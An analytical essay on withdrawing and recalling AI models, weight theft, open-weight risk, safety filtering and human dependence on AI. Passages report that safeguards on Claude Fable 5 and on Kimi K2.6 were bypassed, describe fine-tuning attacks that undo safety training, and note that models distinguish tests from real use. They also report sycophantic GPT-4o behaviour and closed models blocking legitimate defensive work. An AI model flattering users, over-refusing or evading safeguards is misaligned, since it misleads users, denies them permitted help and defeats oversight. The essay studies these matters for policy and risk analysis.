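OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025 without users having to install anything. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that the company finished the rollback for free users overnight and expected to finish it for paying users later the same day. Users who preferred the flattering version could not keep it, because OpenAI had never given them the weights.

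The US government forced a much larger withdrawal in 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to selected cybersecurity partners. Researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and their report reached the government. On 12 June, the government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* calls this the first known use of export controls of this kind.

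Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off for everyone. The suspension covered its own products and cloud services such as Amazon's Bedrock, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). It lasted about 18 days. Some US organisations got Mythos back on 26 June, and Fable returned on 1 July.

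Before Fable came back, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. Every user received the new safeguard at once, whether or not they wanted it. A user who runs an open-weight model privately can leave such a classifier out.

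The same order would have achieved far less if the weights had been published. It could have stopped an American developer from distributing more copies, but people abroad would have kept the ones they had. Even withdrawing a hosted model does not necessarily make its abilities unavailable elsewhere. Anthropic found that several other models, including China's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws and produce the same demonstration of an attack.

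The power to withdraw a model also has drawbacks. Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that a narrow weakness did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Whether or not Anthropic was right, customers lost a tool they relied on because of a decision they could not appeal. Users of an open-weight model could have kept using it. CBS News reports that Hugging Face turned to open-weight models when investigating the July 2026 break-in by AI agents because hosted models had misclassified its work as an attack.

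### Theft compared with publication

Stealing weights by copying them leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice the theft. A thief who wants an advantage over competitors has good reason to keep the copy secret. Fewer people will then have the model than if it had been published, but the developer and the police may not know to look for it. When weights are published, everyone can see that it has happened, and outside researchers can examine the model and warn others about its flaws.

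The law is more useful when weights are stolen than when they are published. Police can search a suspect's property, and a court can order the suspect to delete the files, which it normally could not do to someone who had lawfully downloaded an open-weight model. These powers help little if the thief is unknown or works for a foreign government. The thief can also publish the weights at any time, after which they spread like any other published weights.

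A stolen copy may be more dangerous than the product customers use. Anthropic says Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, and that some of Fable's main safeguards are separate classifiers. Someone who stole only the weights would have the model without those classifiers. Anthropic could not see what the thief was doing or close the thief's account, and any safeguards it added later would protect only the copies on servers it controlled.

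Companies have confirmed losing control of private weights. In October 2022 NovelAI, an American company, disclosed a break-in, and its image-generating models were soon circulating on BitTorrent. In January 2024 a language model from the French company Mistral appeared on Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. The copy carried a watermark, which can help a company trace a leak but cannot undo it. Mensch did not publicly demand the model's removal and jokingly suggested that the uploader credit Mistral.

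Neither case involved the most capable model of its time. Public cases are also a poor guide to how often theft occurs, because they leave out thefts that the thief keeps quiet about and the company never notices or doesn't disclose.

### Keeping weights from being stolen

The most detailed public study of how to prevent weight theft is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. It lists 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing employees to exploiting unknown software flaws. It also defines five levels of security, ranging from one that should stop amateurs to one that should stop the most capable states even when the theft is a top priority for them. RAND judged that the highest level was not yet achievable and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

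Companies can carry out many of RAND's recommendations much sooner. These include keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems, giving fewer people access to the weights, guarding against disloyal employees and hiring outsiders to attempt a theft. Limiting the number of systems can be hard for a company with a popular product, since serving customers around the world may require copies in many data centres.

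In July 2023 seven American AI companies promised the White House that they would invest in protecting unreleased weights from hackers and insiders. Their later commitments are more specific. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's security levels to set how much security a model with a given dangerous capability needs. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it introduced a stricter security standard that included requiring two people to approve certain kinds of access and limiting how fast data can leave its systems. Anthropic did not claim that this would stop a state that specifically targeted the company.

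Limiting the speed of outgoing data works because weights are large. At one gigabit per second, a thief could copy a terabyte of weights in a little over two hours. At a hundredth of that speed, it would take about nine days. If the thief first compressed the weights to a quarter of their size, as Gerganov's software did with LLaMA, copying them at the slower speed would take a little over two days. The limit helps only if someone notices the transfer and stops it before it finishes.

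## When an unrecallable model causes lasting harm

A developer that publishes model weights cannot undo the release, but any harm that results may still be reversible. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts OpenAI's GPT-4o rollback with its irreversible release of gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. The two cases differ in whether OpenAI controlled the copies, which doesn't determine whether any harm is permanent. Some GPT-4o users may have suffered permanent harm even though the model was easy to withdraw, while most copies of gpt-oss-120b are probably used for harmless tasks such as writing code and summarising documents.

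A published model leaves a lasting opportunity for misuse. It causes lasting harm if someone uses it to do something that would otherwise have been harder, defenders fail to stop them, and nobody can repair the damage.

Image generators already meet these conditions. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Many image generators run on a laptop or phone, so misusing them takes little equipment.

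### What a release adds to existing danger

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools make possible. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for assessing it. An analyst names the likely attackers and their methods, estimates how much of the harm already happens without open models, and lists the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence of added harm from open models, considers how easily people could defend against it, and states the remaining uncertainties.

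Kapoor and colleagues assessed the marginal risk of open models for two kinds of misuse. They judged it low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the same models while having better access to their own systems than attackers do. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people, because someone can train an open model further on pictures of one person, and unskilled users can then make images that used to take some skill with Photoshop. Nobody could recall the models in either case, so irreversibility alone does not explain the difference.

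Kapoor and colleagues also examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. Those six could not establish on their own how much open models had added to the dangers, though this doesn't show that the dangers were small. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their own method cannot weigh benefits against risks. It also leaves out dangers that nobody has thought of yet, which is an especially serious limitation when a release can't be undone.

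The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) also considered marginal risk in its 2024 report on open weights. The report's section on policy options, *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, compares restricting publication, monitoring models while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. Monitoring gives officials time to hire experts while the public benefits from open models. It is still a form of trial and error, and a government that discovers a dangerous model this way can strengthen defences against it but cannot withdraw it.

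The result of a marginal-risk assessment depends on the baseline. Suppose ten developers publish models one after another, and each model makes a certain attack 10 per cent easier than the previous one did. Each increase is small, but together they make the attack about 2.6 times as easy. A regulator can detect this cumulative increase by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available before the first release.

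Marginal risk also shrinks after release when software companies fix the flaws a model can find, or when a rival publishes a better model. If another developer would have published an equally capable model three months later, the earlier release adds roughly three months of misuse, however long its copies survive. But one attack during those months could still do permanent damage.

The risk can also grow after release, because people can connect old weights to new search tools or to software that lets a model carry out long tasks. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had used open models to automate the search for software flaws. They rated this risk low, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Both assumptions need checking again as models improve,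 so the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes triggers for re-evaluating models after release. A new evaluation can warn defenders about a model they had considered safe.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, usually reach a given level of ability first. In May 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed them by an average of four months since January, as measured by an index that combines many tests of general ability. Epoch AI had put the gap at three months in October 2025.

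On cyberattacks, two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. This comparison comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute.

| Measured by | Ability | Lag of leading open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
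| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, during most of 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The last figure, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, is for a newer Chinese model, GLM-5.3. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so the figure doesn't show that the cyber gap has started to widen again.

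AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a technically minded beginner could do to ones that need an expert. On these, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model almost seven months older. The network had no active defenders, so we can't tell from these results how often an attack on a real company would succeed.

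AISI also cautions that the lag it measured does not predict when open models will match the large advances that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. If the lag held, open models would catch up to them between August and November. The Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled an open-weight model, Kimi K3, in July. The Decoder reports that in a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the best US models at exploiting software flaws.

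Closed developers who keep a dangerous capability out of public hands may therefore give defenders a few months to prepare. How much this helps depends on how quickly defenders can prepare. Suppose they need D months, and an open-weight model with the capability appears L months after the first closed one. If defenders start as soon as the closed model appears, they will be unprepared for the first D − L months after the open-weight model appears. If L is at least D, they will be ready in time.

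With a lag of four to seven months, companies that need six months to fix their software would be exposed for two months at most. A defence that takes three years to build would leave people exposed for 29 to 32 months, so the developers' restraint would have shortened the dangerous period by only 11 to 19 per cent. And if defenders wait for the open model before doing anything, they will be exposed for the full D months however long the lag was. (AISI tested only cyber skills, so the lag for other dangers, such as biological weapons, could be quite different.)

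### The dispute of July 2026

Kimi K3 performed nearly as well as the best US models, which started a political argument about open weights. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the White House could impose sanctions on the Chinese laboratories that published such models. A year earlier, the Commerce Department had considered putting several of them on its Entity List. That would have effectively barred US companies from using their models without a licence, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026).

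Technology companies responded on 24 July with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its signatories accept that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they still oppose a ban. They argue that open models lower costs, strengthen competition and keep customers from depending on a single provider, and that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. They also warn that a few closed models would become "single points of failure".

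Within days, PPC Land counted 77 signatories. Google and OpenAI signed, although both also sell access to closed models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) calls Anthropic the most prominent holdout.

Amodei replied on 27 July in a post on the Anthropic website. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban, and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He argued that banning US businesses from using open-weight models would do nothing about misuse, because likely attackers are rarely legitimate US businesses. He proposed keeping advanced chips from China, acting against industrial-scale distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one), and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He added that the testing would have to include China to be effective.

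Amodei and the signatories disagree most about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Hugging Face's investigation of the July break-in is a good example in the letter's favor. The company finished it with GLM-5.2 after closed models had blocked its requests, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. A provider could instead give trusted defenders special access to a closed model, but they would then depend on that provider's approval during an emergency.

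Biology is Amodei's main counterexample. He worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. Defenders can probably respond faster in software than in biology, because a company that finds a flaw can send every customer a correction, while vaccinating a population takes much longer.

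The letter also asks for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard is reasonable for fraud or buggy code, where governments can learn from the first cases, but it is a poor one for an attack that could kill a great many people, because the harm would not be demonstrated until the attack had happened.

Each side has a commercial interest in its position. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model, and Anthropic sells access to closed models. These interests are a reason to check their evidence, but not to dismiss either argument.

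### A test for blocking a release

Dries Buytaert, the founder of the website software Drupal, supports open weights but accepts that a government might sometimes have to stop a release. Buytaert (2026), in *Responsibility follows control*, would require clear evidence that the release makes catastrophic harm much easier than closed models and other existing tools already do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce that danger. By catastrophic he means mass casualties or comparable damage to whole systems. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model had reached that threshold, but he thought one eventually would.

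The first requirement is a strict marginal-risk test. The second guards against symbolic bans that send users to another country's models. This is a serious concern because Chinese models made up 41 per cent of Hugging Face downloads in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5 per cent for American ones, according to the Manhattan Institute. NTIA also noted that the risks would persist if other countries able to build such models did not restrict them.

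But if five laboratories are each about to publish a similar model, blocking any one of them achieves little, so every release passes the test under the second requirement. Yet blocking all five might prevent the harm. Regulators would therefore need to consider the effect of a coordinated rule as well as that of a single refusal.

Demanding clear evidence before delaying a release is also harder to justify when a government can lift a mistaken delay but cannot undo a mistaken release, even though would-be users lose real benefits during the delay. For harms on the scale Buytaert has in mind, a credible warning from testing could justify a short delay even if it would not justify a permanent ban.

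### What the provider of a hosted model can see

According to CBS News, Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Anthropic banned and reported the accounts involved, and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. It could do this because Claude is a hosted model. The developer of an open-weight model would ordinarily have no record of the conversations and no account to close.

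However, the report does not make clear how far the users had got before the ban, and a banned user can switch to an open-weight model. Bans therefore protect the public best while open models clearly lag behind closed ones in capability.

Open models do little to stop such a user. The security company Mindgard spent a week removing the restrictions on Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model, largely by interfering with the instructions that govern its replies. According to Mindgard, the model then produced dangerous material on bioweapons and other subjects. CBS News doesn't report that anyone independently checked whether the material would have worked. Mindgard told Moonshot about the problem and had received no reply when the article appeared.

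### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model

Developers usually make a model safer at the end of its training by teaching it to refuse harmful requests. The knowledge needed to answer those requests stays in the weights, and a little further training can get the model to share it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent the model from learning that knowledge at all.

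The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Before training, software flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats. The stricter filter removed all flagged documents, about 8 per cent of those in the main stage of training and 9 per cent in a shorter final stage. In a milder version, a small AI classifier reviewed the documents flagged for the final stage and restored those it judged harmless, so only about 5 per cent of that stage's documents were removed. Filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing power as training.

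O'Brien and colleagues then tested the models with questions about harmless biology related to biological threats. Many of the original multiple-choice questions were too easy to guess, and always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent. The researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a harder test in which the model had to judge each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on that test, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

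More importantly, the researchers tested whether an attacker could put the knowledge back by training the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this far better than models with earlier protections, which attackers could typically undo within several hundred steps.

One of those earlier protections is circuit breaking, which trains a model so that harmful subjects, but not others, scramble its internal processing. It failed quickly even when the researchers trained the model further on ordinary Wikipedia text, whereas filtering withstood the same training.

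Still, the attack took only about 17 hours on two advanced chips, and someone with that hardware could probably train for a week. O'Brien and colleagues hope that good training text will be harder to get than computing power. The dataset they used and its accompanying tests cost more than $200,000 to produce, but they don't know how much text a real attacker would need.

Filtering failed completely when the researchers put the missing information in the model's prompt. A filtered model could use a fact it had never learned after reading a passage that contained it, and connecting the model to a search engine would have the same effect. Circuit breaking helped against this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both further training and supplied passages. The attack is less worrying if the information is easy to find, since a person could search for it without a model,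 but more worrying if the model can combine scattered facts that the person would not have understood.

It is also unclear how far the result extends. The models were small and much less capable than the best open ones, and the tests measured factual knowledge rather than the ability to make a weapon. Casper and colleagues cite another study in which filtering did not work for gpt-oss. They think filtering works better for whole areas of science than for narrow topics or general tendencies such as toxic language. Cybersecurity is a particularly hard case because attacking and defending a system require largely the same knowledge.

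Developers also cannot apply filtering to a model they have already published. Even for new models, Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make that training expensive. The expense may stop an amateur and delay a small criminal group, but it would hardly hinder a government with its own laboratories.

### Releasing a model in stages

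In a staged release, the developer first offers a model through its own servers or to selected testers, and publishes the weights only if no serious problem appears. NTIA considered making this mandatory. While the developer holds the only copies, it can correct mistakes, so each early stage is a reversible trial. The early stages also give defenders time to prepare, if someone tells them what the model can do.

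Publishing the weights, the last stage, remains irreversible, and the earlier stages may not reveal what will happen afterward. Users of a hosted version cannot retrain the weights to remove the safeguards, so the developer must test that attack itself before publication, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* adds that advanced models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes it less reassuring when a test finds no problems. A leak during the early stages can also turn a limited release into a public one, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA model.

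Competition also discourages developers from waiting, because after six months a model may no longer be worth publishing. The Manhattan Institute proposes protecting US laboratories from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each had passed an independent risk evaluation. The schedule would make waiting less of a disadvantage for everyone who took part. But it would also create pressure to pass a doubtful model when its date arrived, so the evaluators would need the power to delay publication.

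### Chips, cloud services and export controls

After a model is published, governments can still restrict some of what people need to run it. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, but only if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. An order to the developer comes too late. Companies that sell chips or rent out computers are more promising targets, because anyone who copies the model still needs hardware to run it.

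This works best for very large models, which need expensive equipment, so many people will run them through a hosting company. Kapoor and colleagues note that companies that specialise in hosting models know which ones they run. These companies could block a dangerous model or watch for misuse. General cloud providers are less likely to know which models their customers run. Users can also reduce the hardware they need by compressing a model or using it to train a smaller one.

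Price is unlikely to deter many attackers in the meantime. AISI calculated that one long run on its simulated network would cost, at advertised rates, about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If a host refused to serve these models, attackers would lose the cheapest and easiest way to use them, but only until another host, perhaps in another country, offered them.

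Export controls on chips have a slower effect. Amodei thinks they would keep China from building more powerful models than America's and make it harder to train dangerous models beyond the reach of US law. That could lengthen the lag and give defenders more time. Smuggling weakens the controls, and distillation lets a lab build a better model than its chips would normally allow. Chips that a company already owns can also keep running any model it has downloaded.

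## Dependence on AI systems already in use

A provider can switch off a hosted model in minutes, but its users may no longer have an alternative to return to. Acemoglu and Lensman assume in their model that some sectors get stuck with a new technology, but they don't explain how. This usually happens gradually, because the longer people use a system, the harder it is for them to leave and the worse their alternatives become.

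Suppose an AI system does a firm harm worth h a year. Apart from that harm, it is worth b a year more to the firm than the best alternative. Leaving involves a one-off switching cost C, which covers money, time, skill and disruption, and the firm looks T years ahead. Leaving then pays only if

h > b + C/T

In the first month, while everyone remembers the old procedure, the cost of leaving the system (C) might be $10,000, and the system's yearly advantage over the alternative (b) might be $20,000. Looking five years ahead, the firm should leave if the harm exceeds $22,000 a year. Three years later, the firm has rebuilt its work around the system, so C is $200,000. The staff who knew the old procedure have left, which makes the alternative worse and raises b to $60,000. Over the next five years, the firm should leave only if the harm exceeds $100,000 a year. The firm will now tolerate more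 than four times as much harm as before, without anyone having decided that it should.

### Rebuilt work and tied data

Maven, a platform that the US military uses for intelligence analysis and targeting, contains prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. When the Pentagon ordered its staff in March 2026 to stop using Anthropic's models, Palantir, which runs Maven, faced rebuilding parts of its software, according to Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). Joe Saunders, the head of a government contractor, estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. In the meantime, some staff went back to searching large datasets with tools such as Excel.

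Data and contracts also make it harder to change suppliers. A customer can usually copy its documents, but an agent configured for one supplier's tools may not run on another's. Pentagon developers expected to lose the agents they had made for sifting data. A new supplier may also need official approval. Anthropic got its top-secret clearance only after 18 months of vetting, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A business that doesn't require such approval could probably change suppliers in weeks, with much of that time spent checking whether its old prompts still gave good answers.

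### Colonoscopists with and without AI

The harm from lost skills is harder to estimate, because researchers first have to establish that people lose them. Some of the best data come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for polyps and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those they performed without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma (a polyp that can become cancerous) in 226 of 795 procedures before (28.4 per cent) and 145 of 648 after (22.4 per cent). The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for this fall.

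The study was observational, so something other than AI may explain the result. The review mentions seasonal variation, trends over time and changes in the mix of patients. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed to workload when the study appeared. The number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may miss more.

A stronger study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors who worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The comparison, planned in advance, covered 5,013 colonoscopies and measured the share in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

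| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results differed significantly between the first phase and the last, but the trial can't rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. AI also made no detectable difference to the experienced doctors' results while they had it, so they may never have relied on it.

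The studies also differed in that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. If so, a hospital could recover by working without AI for a while, though its doctors would miss some polyps in the meantime. A hospital that no longer had doctors trained to work unaided would need much longer. Pedersen and colleagues cite research that put the experience needed for adequate detection at 325 colonoscopies in men and 539 in women.

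### The enrichment paradox

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, offer a mathematical model in which such losses can become nearly permanent. H is human capability, from 0 to 1, and D is the share of work that people delegate to AI. Capability changes at the rate

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first part is learning, which comes only from the work people still do themselves. It is slow for people who know very little, and the small number ε, set at 0.01, lets complete beginners start at all. The second part is forgetting, which grows with delegation. Delegation changes at the rate

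dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δ(1 − D)D²

where K is the AI's capability. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are (the first part) and when others delegate (the second). As long as K is below 1, these equations have two stable outcomes. Either people keep their full skill and delegate nothing, or they delegate everything and know nothing.

Park and colleagues then simulated 100 people over 200 steps, with random variation. When K was below 0.80, average capability stayed above 0.80. It was 0.59 at K = 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and under 0.05 at 0.95. They call this collapse the enrichment paradox, because a better AI leaves people less capable. Under other assumptions, the threshold ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. The equations alone produce no sudden change until K reaches 1. Park and colleagues say the threshold is a hypothesis until long-term studies test it.

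The evidence for the model is weaker than the number of data sources suggests. The forgetting rate for each skill comes from a single figure, such as the 21 per cent relative fall in Poland over 12 weeks, so the model is bound to reproduce that figure. The model is also fitted to school mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, with internet use as a proxy for delegation, but nearly all of those tests predate ChatGPT.

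The claim about recovery has a more basic problem. Park and colleagues write that a society that delegates for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover. But without the AI, D is 0, forgetting stops, and capability H grows at α(H + ε)(1 − H), rising from zero to one half in about 4.6/α. The paper's timescale of 1/(αε), or 100/α, is more than 20 times as long because it ignores that learning speeds up once people know a little.

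Recovery could still take centuries if α is tiny. The fit to mathematics scores gives α = 0.013, and if that is a yearly rate, 4.6/α is about 350 years. But the same fit gives a forgetting rate of only 0.004, so a decade of complete delegation would reduce people's capability by only about 4 per cent. The fit therefore doesn't support a scenario in which a society loses a skill in ten years and needs centuries to regain it.

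Park and colleagues also simulated protected practice, in which people must do a fixed share of tasks without AI. At K = 0.9, a share of 20 per cent raised final capability from 0.159 to 0.305. They correctly describe this as preserving 92 per cent more capability, but people still ended up with less than a third of full skill. Keeping them above half of full skill required a share of 40 per cent.

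| Finding | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|
| Polish doctors found fewer adenomas unaided after AI arrived | Measured, observational |
| Norwegian doctors showed no significant loss after giving up AI | Measured, prospective but not randomised |
| Human capability collapses when K passes about 0.85 | Simulated |
| Recovery takes centuries | Inferred from the model, and doubtful |
| Doing 20% of tasks unaided nearly doubles remaining capability | Simulated |

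### The removal of GPT-4o

Some users find it hard to leave a system because they are attached to it. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested. Some had built their working habits around the old model, and others treated it as a companion. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to restore GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

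GPT-4o's final retirement from ChatGPT came six months later, on 13 February 2026. When OpenAI announced it on 29 January, the company said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users the previous October, so that share could mean hundreds of thousands of people. The figure also understates how many people wanted the model, because free users had been unable to choose it since August.

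OpenAI restored GPT-4o quickly and cheaply because it still had the weights. Users could copy their prompts and conversations into another model, but no amount of technical work would let them reproduce the way GPT-4o had replied to them. How long people take to get over that loss probably varies a great deal.

The episode also shows how users' attachment to a model can make a correction harder. OpenAI had withdrawn a flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025, and some of the model's admirers missed the same warmth that critics distrusted. A provider that depends on subscriptions has a reason to give these users what they want. The extra six months probably made the second removal easier, because most people had become used to newer models by then.

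### The federal phase-out of Claude

The Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out.

According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, several agencies acted within days. The federal personnel office blocked Claude the same day, and by the end of the following week it was unavailable at the Treasury. The Department of Homeland Security told its staff to set up firewall blocks. An agency can fairly easily turn off a chatbot that employees open in a separate window, even if they miss it.

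The Pentagon had built Claude into larger systems and took longer to stop using it. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, said in June that the transition was about two-thirds complete (MeriTalk). By 10 September it was about 90 per cent complete (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Pentagon did not announce that it had finished until after a court ruling on 25 September, at least a month past the original deadline. People familiar with the matter told the BBC that staff were still using Claude a week before the announcement, including in military operations against Iran (MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*).

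The Pentagon therefore took seven months or somewhat more to leave Claude, well short of the 12 to 18 months Saunders had estimated for recertification. It had the unusual advantages of an order from the top and competitors ready to sign contracts. Claude also kept running during the transition because, as the court found, Anthropic could not shut down models it had already delivered. ChatGPT's users had no such protection when OpenAI removed GPT-4o.

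The harm from the change is harder to judge because most of the people describing it had something at stake. Michael told reporters that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) quotes Palantir's technology chief as claiming that the replacement had no operational impact, but Palantir has military contracts to protect. In March, contractors and officials who preferred Claude, some of whom had built their own workflows on it, had predicted a serious loss of productivity.

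Litigation added to the difficulty. In late March a federal judge in California suspended the government-wide ban. AP (2026) reported that in April an appeals court in Washington refused to block the Pentagon's own exclusion of Anthropic. Other agencies could therefore use Claude again, but defence contractors could not use it in their Pentagon work. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for the company's public criticism. It also ruled against final orders by eight other agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

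On 25 September the Washington court upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the court applied a different statute, which does not require the supplier to have hostile intentions.

For most of the year, nobody knew whether the phase-out would last. Military Times reports that one agency's information chief planned to delay it in the hope of a settlement. Contractors had to choose between moving quickly to a competitor and leaving in a way that would let them return. A court ruling canceling the order to stop using the system would not restore workflows that an agency had already taken apart.

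### Changing suppliers and giving up AI

Many companies can switch models far more easily. Several suppliers accept requests in a similar format, so a programmer can often replace one model with another by changing a few lines of code. Marketplaces such as OpenRouter offer many models through a single connection. In October 2026 the three most used models on OpenRouter were Chinese, according to Hindustan Times. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer service alongside mostly American models, and DoorDash sends some internal tasks to Moonshot's Kimi.

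US companies are adopting these models because they are cheaper and perform well enough, so for many tasks the savings must outweigh the switching costs. The models also have open weights, so a customer that keeps its own copy cannot lose it the way ChatGPT's users lost GPT-4o. Some US officials still worry that cheap models will make American companies dependent on China. OpenRouter's figures come from developers who chose a service that makes switching easy, so they are weak evidence of how easily hospitals or armies could switch.

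Even perfect competition between suppliers would not make it easier to stop using AI. The Pentagon moved from Anthropic to OpenAI, Google and xAI. Michael told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake, and his remedy was to use several. One official told Vincent that staff must put every piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in. The phase-out is therefore good evidence of how hard it is to change suppliers, but it provides very little evidence of how hard it is to do without AI, apart from the reports of people going back to Excel.

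Being able to switch easily between AI models may deepen dependence on AI. A firm that can always find another model has less reason to keep people who can work without one. If all the available models share a flaw, changing suppliers won't help. If the same process happens across a whole society, people could lose influence as well as skills.

### Keeping a way out

Preparing to leave an AI system is easiest when an organisation first adopts it. The US health department told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives" on 2 March 2026, three days after the president's order. An inventory of dependencies and alternatives, made at adoption and kept up to date, would show which tasks would stop if the system became unavailable.

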